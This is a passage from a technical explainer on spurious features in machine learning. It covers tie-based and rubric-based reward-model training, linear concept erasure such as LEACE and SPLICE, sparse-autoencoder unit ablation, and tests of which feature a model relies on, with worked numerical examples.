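| Training data | Usual correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
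|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a better hotel | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| The same with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

In a separate test with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% no matter how many ordinary pairs were added, but rose to about 70% when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

A model learns nothing from a tie that it already scores as equal, so *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) chooses the ties with the largest score differences. On hotels with reversed correlations, 500 such ties gave an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, safe answers usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy on that task was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

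The researchers made these ties by replacing irrelevant details of a hotel or deleting emojis, so they knew the two versions were equally good. With real answers, a large score difference may mean that one answer really is better, and the same rule would then pick the false ties first. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to build reliable ties.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) always labels the answer with the less favoured style as the winner of a tie, rather than choosing at random, so that the average difference in style across all the training data is zero. The paper acknowledges that this does not remove the effect of a correlation between style and facts. In the formula above, setting μs to zero leaves −κμc in the numerator, so with enough training the model could start to penalise the style it used to reward.

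### Letting a language model edit the answers

A language model can produce edited answers for large datasets, where writing them by hand would be too slow. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use one to make both kinds of pair that a reward model needs:

1. The language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
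2. It rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the winner.
3. The researchers also attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, because neither answer is any use there.
4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on these together with the original data.

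Nobody has to list the spurious features. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. All three models started from Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to other questions.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
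| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Causal rubrics | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

For models that compare two answers directly, most of the improvement came in safety and reasoning. Reward models that score each answer separately gained an average of 2 points over RRM, but their accuracy on harder chat was 3.3 points lower.

Srivastava and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 32 answers to each prompt. GPT-4 then compared the two models' choices. It picked the causal-rubrics model's answer in 44.8% of cases and the standard model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4's judgments may be biased by length or style, so this is weaker evidence than the RewardBench scores.

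The editing model can introduce correlations too. Srivastava and colleagues recognise that an edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. To counter this, they also pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. But a network could learn to ignore length only when both answers are irrelevant and still reward it the rest of the time. The results are consistent with this concern. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, but a different kind did best on reWordBench, which tests whether superficial changes to the text affect the scores. In those ties, the editing model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its original style.

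The editor's writing style could also become a shortcut. The edited answer wins only when the edit is an improvement, so the style doesn't predict which answer wins if improvements and deteriorations are equally common. If filtering left 800 improvements and 200 deteriorations, the edited answer would win 80% of the time, and the reward model could learn to prefer the editor's style. A developer can check for this imbalance by counting the edits of each kind that remain after filtering.

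Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the average gain over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They see the remaining gain as a sign that the method does more than transfer the editor's knowledge. That seems fair, but about half of the original gain depended on the stronger editor.

Balanced data cannot correct an editor or judge that is wrong about quality. A commenter on the forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes a developer who can observe only whether an answer looks good after a careful check, not whether it is good. Ties based on careful checks reduce the weight on features that impress only a hasty reader, but not on features that also mislead a careful one. A reply to the comment agrees that tie training cannot improve on the judgement behind the ties.

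### Splitting the representation instead of adding pairs

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, keep the original preference pairs and change the network. Their reward model divides its internal representation of an answer into a causal part and a non-causal part. Four components shape the division:

- The reward depends only on the causal part.
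- A penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold.
- A second predictor tries to work out the preferred answer from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the predictor fail.
- The two parts together must be able to reconstruct the original representation.

They trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematical solutions and on dialogue, and also tested them on other datasets. They report more accurate reward models, better language models after training with those rewards, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

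It is less clear why the division should separate core features from spurious ones, because the method separates what predicts people's preferences from what doesn't, and spurious features predict them too. If length predicts preferences, the second predictor can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction requirement then favours putting it in the causal part. Only the limit on information discourages the causal part from storing length, if quality already predicts the preference. The limit may not help if length is informative or is easier to store than quality.

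### When no example disagrees

If colour matches the digit in every image, training cannot show which of the two the developer meant the model to use, but the developer can ask a person. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), describes a method that trains several classifiers on the same labels so that a person can choose between them. The method also needs unlabelled images from the place where people will use the model, including some in which the colour does not match the digit.

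1. Train two or more classifiers that all fit the labelled data.
2. At the same time, penalise them for making related predictions on the unlabelled images.
3. Show a person images on which the classifiers disagree, and keep the classifier that matches the person's answers.

The penalty is the mutual information between the two classifiers' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. If both classifiers use colour and the two digits are equally common, the penalty is 1 bit. If one uses shape and the other colour, and the colours of the unlabelled images are random, the penalty is zero. A single image whose shape and colour indicate different digits can then show which classifier the person wants.

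The result depends on the unlabelled data. If colour still matches the digit in 90% of those images, the shape and colour classifiers have a mutual information of 0.53 bits. Training can reduce their mutual information by making one classifier deviate from both shape and colour, so the pair with the lowest penalty may not contain a good shape classifier.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrate a similar approach on photographs of tanks in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. Concept extrapolation is their term for finding the different meanings that fit a set of examples and then choosing among them. They trained a classifier on photographs of tanks in bright light and forests without tanks in dim light, and it learned to use brightness. Their software then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels. The two unlabelled photographs on which the classifiers differed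 most were enough to show that one used brightness and the other used the presence of tanks. The demonstration includes no accuracy figures or technical details, so it does not show how reliably the approach works.

Every approach is harder with many candidate features. Ten yes-or-no spurious features and a yes-or-no label make 2,048 groups. Ten thousand examples would average fewer than five per group, and most groups would be empty because the features usually agree. Ties can be used without naming the features, but in a linear model each tie restricts only one combination of weights. Removing the weight on 100 independent spurious features would take at least 100 ties, each restricting a different combination.

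The number of possible classifiers grows even faster. If k yes-or-no features always agree in training, the training data covers only two of their 2^k combinations, and a classifier can label the others either way. So 4 classifiers fit the training data with two features, 64 with three and about a billion with five. Two classifiers picked at random from 20 single-feature rules would include the shape rule only 10% of the time.

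A person who compares two classifiers may be choosing between two that both use the wrong feature. If one uses ink colour and the other paper brightness, one of them will still be right on any image where they disagree. Labelling ten such images is therefore a better test than labelling one. If the handwriting is clear, a classifier that uses shape should get all ten right. If ink and paper are unrelated to the digit in the new images, the chance that one of the two wrong classifiers gets all ten right is about 0.2%.

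Asking a person which feature they meant also requires features that the person can inspect. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the right. A person can easily say whether the goal was the coin or the right-hand end, and an agent that was still unsure could satisfy both goals by picking up the coin on its way to the right. It would be much harder to show someone two abstract concepts inside an advanced system and ask which one they meant.

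## Removing a feature from the inputs or the internal representation

A developer who doesn't want a model to use colour may want its output to stay the same when an image is recoloured, or may want its internal representation to carry no information about colour. These two aims conflict when features are correlated.

The thousand digits show why. As before, x is the shape (+1 for a one), y is the colour (+1 for red), and their correlation is 0.9.

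| Image | Count | x | x − 0.9y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue zero | 475 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Red zero | 25 | −1 | −1.9 |
| Blue one | 25 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Red one | 475 | 1 | 0.1 |

Recolouring a digit does not change its shape number x, but x still predicts colour because it averages 0.9 among red digits and −0.9 among blue ones. Subtracting 0.9 times the colour number y, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, removes this correlation, because x − 0.9y averages zero for both colours. But recolouring a digit changes x − 0.9y by 1.8, since the term that cancels the correlation depends on colour. The only weighted sums of x and y that are uncorrelated with colour are multiples of x − 0.9y.

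A model only has to stop responding to colour to keep working when the colours change. Hiding the colour information is a stricter goal, and it also removes some of the information about shape. That stricter goal makes more sense for a protected attribute such as gender.

### Deleting an input

If the feature is a separate input, the developer can leave it out. A summary by the Stanford AI Lab gives three reasons why accuracy may then fall: the core features may be too noisy to suffice without the spurious one, removing the spurious feature may damage the core features, or the training data may contain too little variety.

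*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) isolates the last of these. In its example, the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, so it adds no information to the core features. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the label is 2. Training chooses the smallest weights that fit this example, as a tiny ridge penalty would.

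Without s, these weights are 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, the model can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. Since s contains αz₂, this model's prediction is 2z₁ + αz₂, which gives z₂ an effective weight of α even though z₂ was zero in the only example.

The true weight on z₂ is 2. The model with s gives z₂ a weight of α, which is off by |α − 2|, and the model without s gives it a weight of 0, which is off by 2. Deleting s raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. For example, the right answer for an input with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 is 2, and the model without s predicts 0. If α = 3, the model with s predicts 3, so deleting s raises the error from 1 to 2. If α = −1, the model with s predicts −1, so deleting s lowers the error from 3 to 2.

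The general condition follows the same reasoning. Let a be the part of the label that depends on directions absent from the training data, and let b be the same part of the spurious feature. A model without the spurious feature misses a, and a model that gives it a weight of w misses a − wb. The full model therefore has the lower squared error exactly when w has the same sign as the average of ab over the test data, and

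|w| < 2 × |average of ab| / (average of b²)

The weight itself depends only on the training data:

w = β·Πθ / (1 + β·Πβ)

Here θ and β are the true weights that produce the label and the spurious feature, respectively, and Π keeps only the directions that occur in training. In the example, w = 2/(1 + 1) = 1.

Because a and b depend on the test data, the same deletion can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang add a third core feature, so that the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. From the same kind of training example, the full model learns effective weights of 2, 2 and −2. The weight on z₂ is correct, but the weight on z₃ is further from the true value of 2 than a weight of zero would be. Deleting s therefore hurts groups in which z₂ varies a lot and helps groups in which z₃ varies a lot. (The paper's discussion of this example swaps the two groups.) If z₂ and z₃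 are uncorrelated, deletion raises the error when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

### Why balanced data does not settle it

Deleting a spurious feature can be unsafe even if the feature is unrelated to the label in both training and test data. Khani and Liang prove that no condition on the values of the feature and the label alone can guarantee that deletion is safe, except when one is a multiple of the other, in which case deletion never helps.

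In Khani and Liang's example, the label is z₁ + z₃ and the spurious feature s is z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The two training inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Both have s = 1, but the label is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The model without s learns to predict z₁, and the model with s learns ⅔z₁ − ⅓z₂ + ⅓s. The first two rows below are their test inputs, and the other two are a test set on which the result reverses.

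| Test input | s | Label | Prediction without s | Prediction with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −⅓ |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −⅓ |
| (0, −2, 1, −4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, 1, −4) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Both test sets have the same labels and the same values of s as the training data. Deleting s reduces the error on one and increases it on the other, so the developer also needs to know how the core features vary.

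Removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the label and the spurious feature depend on different core features. Khani and Liang tested this by placing two handwritten digits side by side. The label was the left digit, and the model also received the right digit's label as an extra input, which matched the left one 90% of the time. With 1,000 training examples, deleting the extra input raised accuracy from 53.4% to 64.1% on pairs that differed, but lowered it from 96.6% to 94.8% on pairs that matched. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1%. The differences shrank with more training data, as the theory predicts, because more examples leave fewer directions unseen.

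### Deleting one of several spurious features

If a model uses two spurious features, deleting one can increase its reliance on the other. Suppose the label is again 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The smallest weights that fit are ⅔ each on z₁, s₁ and s₂. If the developer deletes s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ rise to 1. The effective weight on z₂, which should be 2, goes from −2 to −3.

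Khani and Liang saw a small effect of this kind in photographs of celebrities. Their network predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, and its inputs included separate values for hair colour and earrings. After they removed hair colour, accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. The drop in accuracy from the worst possible change to the earrings input rose slightly, from 15.4 points to 16.8.

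### Earrings and identity terms

The next table shows the results when they also deleted the earrings input. This removed only the separate input, because the earrings were still visible in the photographs. The last column gives the results for a remedy described below.

| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings input | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
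| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Deleting the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised accuracy in the smallest group by almost 26 points. It also made the model robust to errors in that input. The network that kept the input gave the correct answer under both of the input's possible values for only 66.7% of the photographs.

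In a second test, Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder in a dataset of online comments. Accuracy at detecting toxic comments fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The gap between the terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8 among non-toxic comments, and from 70.1 to 28.4 among toxic ones. The changes were largest for comments containing "gay", where accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of the lost accuracy had come from matching biased labels, since annotators had marked a comment as toxic for stating that a user was gay.

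Their remedy for the lost accuracy is self-training, which needs unlabelled examples:

1. Train a model with the spurious feature on the labelled data.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model without the spurious feature on both sets.

In the linear case, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes the same predictions as the full one without needing s, so it also makes the same mistakes. In the example with one training point, it learns 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is −1, it gives z₂ a weight of −1, and simply deleting s would have been better.

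On the photographs, self-training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also kept nearly all of the gain for people who wore only earrings, although the theory predicts that the new model would copy the full model's errors on that group.

### Erasing a concept from a representation

Often the spurious feature, such as the water in a photograph, is not a separate input that a developer can drop. The developer can instead try to remove the feature from the network's activations. Most methods for this assume that the network represents a concept along a few directions.

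Iterative nullspace projection finds these directions with probes:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Subtract from every activation its component along the classifier's weight vector.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until none can predict the concept better than a constant guess.

A probe for a concept uses whatever predicts that concept. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cows that usually stand on grass. A probe for grass can use the cow's horns, so projecting out the probe's direction also removes information about horns.

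Suppose the activations for the digits contain the exact shape and a reading of the colour with a noise variance of 0.19. The best linear probe for colour puts a weight of 0.5 on the colour reading and 0.45 on the shape. After projecting out the probe's direction, the remaining activations explain only about a tenth of the shape's variance.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in 2022, in theory and in experiments, that this procedure damages useful parts of the representation that are unrelated to the concept. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues respond by training a probe for the concept and a probe for the label together and forcing their directions to be perpendicular. In the example, this would leave the shape almost intact. But colour would still be predictable from the shape, so the method suits a developer who wants the model to stop responding to colour but doesn't suit one who needs to hide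 colour.

### The smallest change that hides a concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a concept is hidden from linear classifiers if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. For example, hiding whether a digit is red or blue requires the red digits and the blue digits to have the same average activation.

If the average activations are the same for every class, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess. The usual losses are convex, meaning that they curve upwards, so replacing every activation with the average for its class cannot increase the classifier's average loss. Every example then looks the same, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier. If the averages differ, a classifier can get a lower logistic loss than any constant guess by putting a little weight on the difference.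 The averages are equal exactly when the concept has zero covariance with every activation.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change that achieves this, measured by average squared distance. For a concept that is a single number, such as colour, the method amounts to two regressions. It predicts the concept from the activations, and then subtracts from each activation the part that this prediction explains:

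new h = h − ẑ × Cov(h, z) / Var(ẑ)

Here h is an activation, z is the concept, and ẑ is the best linear prediction of z from all the activations, shifted to have a mean of zero. If the activations are x for shape and y for colour, and the concept is colour, then ẑ is y. The colour activation becomes zero and the shape activation becomes x − 0.9y.

LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than nullspace projection. To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360, and afterward a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

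### What erasure costs the core feature

Even the smallest change loses core information, and the loss has a simple lower limit. Let x and y be core and spurious features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let u be any quantity that is uncorrelated with y. Split x into ρy and a remainder r, which has a variance of 1 − ρ². Since u is uncorrelated with y, its covariance with x equals its covariance with r. A squared covariance is never larger than the product of the two variances, so

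share of x's variance that u explains = Cov(u, r)² / Var(u) ≤ 1 − ρ²

A weighted sum of quantities that are each uncorrelated with y is also uncorrelated with y, so the limit applies to a whole representation. The limit is the share of variance that the correlation leaves unexplained, which is 19% at a correlation of 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. When this share is small, it also inflates the variance of regression weights. No method can exceed the limit if it must linearly hide the concept in data with that correlation.

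The limit applies to variance and does not cap accuracy. In the table of digits, x − 0.9y is negative for every zero and positive for every one, so a linear classifier can still get every digit right. But the magnitude for an ordinary digit has shrunk from 1 to 0.1, so noise causes more errors. If the network's shape reading contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, accuracy from that reading falls from almost 100% to 65%.

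The same table shows that linear hiding is incomplete. The sign of x − 0.9y matches the colour in 95% of the images, although logistic regression trained to predict colour would give x − 0.9y a weight of zero. The 50 exceptions have values large enough to balance the other 950 in the average. A non-linear classifier could also use the size of x − 0.9y to identify the exceptions, and then recover every colour.

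Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to hide the concept more thoroughly by finding a projection that gives the activations the same distribution for every value of the concept, not just the same average. For the two-number digits, this would require setting both numbers to zero, which would also delete the shape. Their method lets the developer choose how many dimensions to keep, and so how much of the concept to leave in.

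A developer who only wants the model to stop responding to colour can avoid losing shape information by fitting LEACE on images with random colours. Shape and colour are then uncorrelated, so the formula deletes the colour number and leaves x unchanged. In the original images, colour could still be predicted from shape, but this does not matter for that purpose.

### Tests on biographies and parts of speech

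Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. They measured how accurately a classifier identified each person's profession, and how much the share of people it correctly identified within a profession typically differed between men and women.

| Representation and classifier | Accuracy | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
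| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier brought back most of the difference, even though a linear model still could not recover gender from the activations. This is possible because men and women can have the same average activation overall but different averages among nurses. Similarly, x − 0.9y has the same average for blue and red digits, but it is −0.1 for blue zeros and −1.9 for red zeros.

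They also used LEACE to erase parts of speech from every layer of several language models. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, which hides the concept equally well but changes the activations more, raised the loss to 3.24. Using only the older method would therefore have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Some of the increase under LEACE may also come from losing information that is merely correlated with parts of speech.

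### When the core feature reveals the concept completely

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give an example where erasing the right direction appears to fail. A language model uses only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. Its representation has one axis for grammatical number (singular or plural) and another for the verb. Erasing the number axis should be what the researcher wants, but the verb axis still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. Removing that information would require erasing the verb as well.

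Guerner and colleagues therefore kept the erasure method and changed how they tested it. They combined the number part of one context's representation with the verb part of another's, as if the two were independent. The number can no longer be inferred from the verb in this mixture, so erasing the number axis counts as a success. By this measure, a single direction from LEACE held much of the information about verb number in English and little else. They could use such a direction to control the number of the next word in two language models, but the same approach did not work for grammatical gender in French.

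### Preserving the covariance with the label

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second requirement to LEACE. Its method, SPLICE, makes the smallest linear change to the activations that reduces their covariance with the concept to zero and leaves their covariance with the label unchanged. SPLICE works only if, once the activations are rescaled to have the same variance in every direction, the directions that covary with the concept do not overlap with those that covary with the label. This condition cannot hold if colour and shape always agree.

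For the digits, SPLICE turns the shape number into (x − 0.9y)/0.19. Dividing by 0.19, the share of the shape's variance that y does not explain, restores the covariance with the shape to 1. An ordinary digit now has a value of ±0.53 instead of ±0.1, but an odd one has a value of ±10. The new number has a variance of 5.3 and still explains only 19% of the shape's variance, so SPLICE restores the size of the signal without restoring any information.

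Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that LEACE and SPLICE lead to exactly the same predictions if the developer refits the final linear classifier without a penalty on its weights, because the classifier can rescale the activations itself. The choice between the two methods can matter if the developer does not refit the classifier, or refits it with a penalty, since larger activations need smaller weights.

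They tested the case with a penalty using two datasets. In biographies, they erased gender and predicted whether the person was a professor. In online comments, they erased the language and predicted toxicity. As the correlation between the erased concept and the label grew stronger, SPLICE beat LEACE by a growing margin in both overall and worst-group accuracy on test data without the correlation.

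They tested the case without refitting by having three Llama language models continue sentences such as "The plumber wanted that". Each profession had one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and another for factual links, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

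| Model | Stereotype: original | Stereotype: LEACE | Stereotype: SPLICE | Fact: original | Fact: LEACE | Fact: SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the stereotype effect and slightly reversed it. SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE did, but it strengthened that effect by more than half in the two older models and weakened it by almost 30% in Llama 3, although the paper's text describes the effect as increased or preserved.

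Keeping the covariance can also require large changes to the activations, and SPLICE sometimes failed when Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters applied it to middle layers. They have no theory of when it should do better than LEACE.

### Switching off learned units

The methods described so far need labels for the concept. A sparse autoencoder learns without labels to rebuild a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction belongs to a unit that is active on only a few inputs, and ideally these inputs share one recognisable concept.

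If an autoencoder gives each feature its own unit, a developer can find and switch off the units that represent the spurious feature. But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso show in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that an autoencoder with fewer units than there are features mixes correlated features together. In one example, an autoencoder has a single unit for two features. One feature is present in 25% of the inputs, and the other is present only in a fifth of those inputs. The unit points mostly in the direction of the common feature, with about a quarter as much of the rare one mixed in.

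The unit learns a mixture of the two features because that reconstructs the activations better. In a version without constant terms, a unit that represents only the common feature would have an average squared error of 0.05, because it always misses the rare one. The mixture lowers the error to 0.038. If the features are negatively correlated, the unit includes a negative amount of the other feature. If they are independent, it learns one feature correctly. If they are positively correlated but can each occur alone, a strong enough penalty on activity can also prevent the mixing when the correlation is weak.

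Switching off a mixed unit also removes part of the correlated core feature. To see how common mixing is in practice, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B and measured how much the existing units moved along the new units' directions. This movement was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 units or fewer, but still present in those with 65,536.

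Making the autoencoder wider causes a different problem, because a general unit can stop responding to inputs that a more specific unit covers. For example, a unit for American cities might not respond to New York if New York has its own unit, so switching off the general unit would leave New York in the representation. Chanin and colleagues could balance the two problems by changing how much weight training gives to small groups of units, but they could not eliminate either.

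### Letting people choose the units

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested whether people can remove a shortcut by choosing which units to switch off. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

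1. Find the units that most affect the classifier's output. There were 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. Look at the texts that activate each unit and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia units and 43 of the Gemma units irrelevant, including units that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant units to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies.

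They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Pythia, accuracy | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Same number of random units off | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Chosen units off | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Chosen units off, retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
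| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

After retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Linear erasure fitted on the same training biographies could not have done this. Gender and profession had a correlation of 1 in those biographies, so erasing gender would have erased everything that linearly separates the two professions. SHIFT succeeded because the autoencoders had learned their units from general text, where gender and profession vary separately, and because people judged which units mattered.

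The experiment suited the method in some ways, because the researchers who judged the units had also chosen the shortcut, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of example texts. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same unit differently. The method also cannot remove information from the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Switching off the chosen units in Gemma left accuracy on the worst group at only 50% before retraining, so some of those units probably carried information about profession as well.

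## Testing which feature a model relies on

Every method for reducing a model's use of a feature can fail without lowering accuracy on ordinary test images. To find out whether a model still uses colour, a developer has to test it on images in which colour and shape indicate different answers.

### The four-cell test

Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, or cells. For the digits, these are blue 0s, red 0s, blue 1s and red 1s. In the basic test, a developer trains a classifier only on blue 0s and red 1s, so that either feature alone predicts every label, and then checks how the classifier labels red 0s and blue 1s.

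| What the classifier uses | Answer for a red zero | Answer for a blue one |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Zero | One |
| Colour | One | Zero |
| Neither (it always answers "one") | One | One |

The developer needs to test both red 0s and blue 1s. A classifier that always answers "1" would seem to use colour if tested only on red 0s, and shape if tested only on blue 1s.

Averaging over the two cells removes this kind of bias. Suppose the classifier's log-odds for "one" are ax + by + c, where x is the shape, y is the colour and c is a constant preference for one answer. The log-odds for the answer that matches the shape are a − b − c for a red zero and a − b + c for a blue one. Their average is a − b, which is positive if the classifier relies more on shape than on colour.

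This version of the test shows which feature a model learns to rely on when both fit the training data equally well. If a trained model already exists, the developer can skip the special training and score the model on the same two cells.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

The next table gives the results of two models on the thousand digits with poor handwriting. One relies almost entirely on colour and the other on shape.

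| Group | Images | Colour model, number right | Shape model, number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue zeros | 475 | 474 | 442 |
| Red zeros | 25 | 1 | 23 |
| Blue ones | 25 | 1 | 23 |
| Red ones | 475 | 474 | 442 |
| Average accuracy | | 95% | 93% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 4% | 92% |

The colour model has the better average, although it gets nearly every digit with an unusual colour wrong.

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure when the groups are small. In a group of 25 images, each mistake lowers accuracy by four percentage points. Taking the minimum also tends to select a group that scored low by chance, so a model with a true accuracy of 93% in every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy of only about 89% on average. A test set with several hundred images in every group avoids most of this problem.

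A low score on red zeros could also mean that those zeros are harder to read. The developer can check by recolouring an image, which leaves the handwriting the same, and seeing whether the model's answer changes. As with training images, some test images should go through the recolouring tool without changing colour, in case the tool leaves a halo that affects the answer.

### Why importance scores can mislead

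Many developers instead use feature-importance scores, which rate how much each feature matters. When features are correlated, different scoring methods can produce very different results. Suppose the task is to predict the shape number x, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the colour number y. One model outputs x and another outputs y.

| Score | Shape model: shape | Shape model: colour | Colour model: shape | Colour model: colour |
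|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the feature and the output | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error after retraining without the feature | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The correlation score is 0.9 for colour even in a model that ignores colour. The retraining score is the same for both models because it measures what a new model can learn from the data, not what the existing model does. It also makes shape look unimportant, because removing shape loses only the share of its variance that colour does not explain, 1 − ρ², which would be 0.02 at a correlation of 0.99.

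Shuffling a feature's values among the test images works in this example because it creates red 0s and blue 1s. But it can fail when many inputs carry the same information. Suppose a model averages 100 background pixels that always agree with one another and with the label. Shuffling a single pixel raises the squared error by 0.0002, so every pixel looks irrelevant, while shuffling all 100 together raises it by 2.

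An experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) is designed to mislead scores based on correlation. In the training images, one feature is present in every positive example and absent from every negative one. A second feature has a correlation of −0.8 with the positive label, so the model should learn to ignore it or treat it as evidence against a positive answer. In the test images, that correlation is about +0.6, so positive answers tend to come with the second feature, and a correlation score could count it as evidence in favour.

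An easier check is to train a separate model on the suspect feature alone. Researchers tried this on the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, and models that saw only the second sentence did much better than chance. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies the same idea to a fake news collection by training a model on metadata alone. According to the paper, the benchmark deserves scrutiny if such a model succeeds.

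Successful prediction from metadata does not show that a model with access to the whole text uses the metadata. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (2026) therefore recommends reporting this kind of check together with an intervention that changes the evidence and a rerun with a stronger model. In the paper's test on an artificial question-answering dataset, removing the most suspicious group of examples widened the out-of-distribution gap.

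### A strength for each feature

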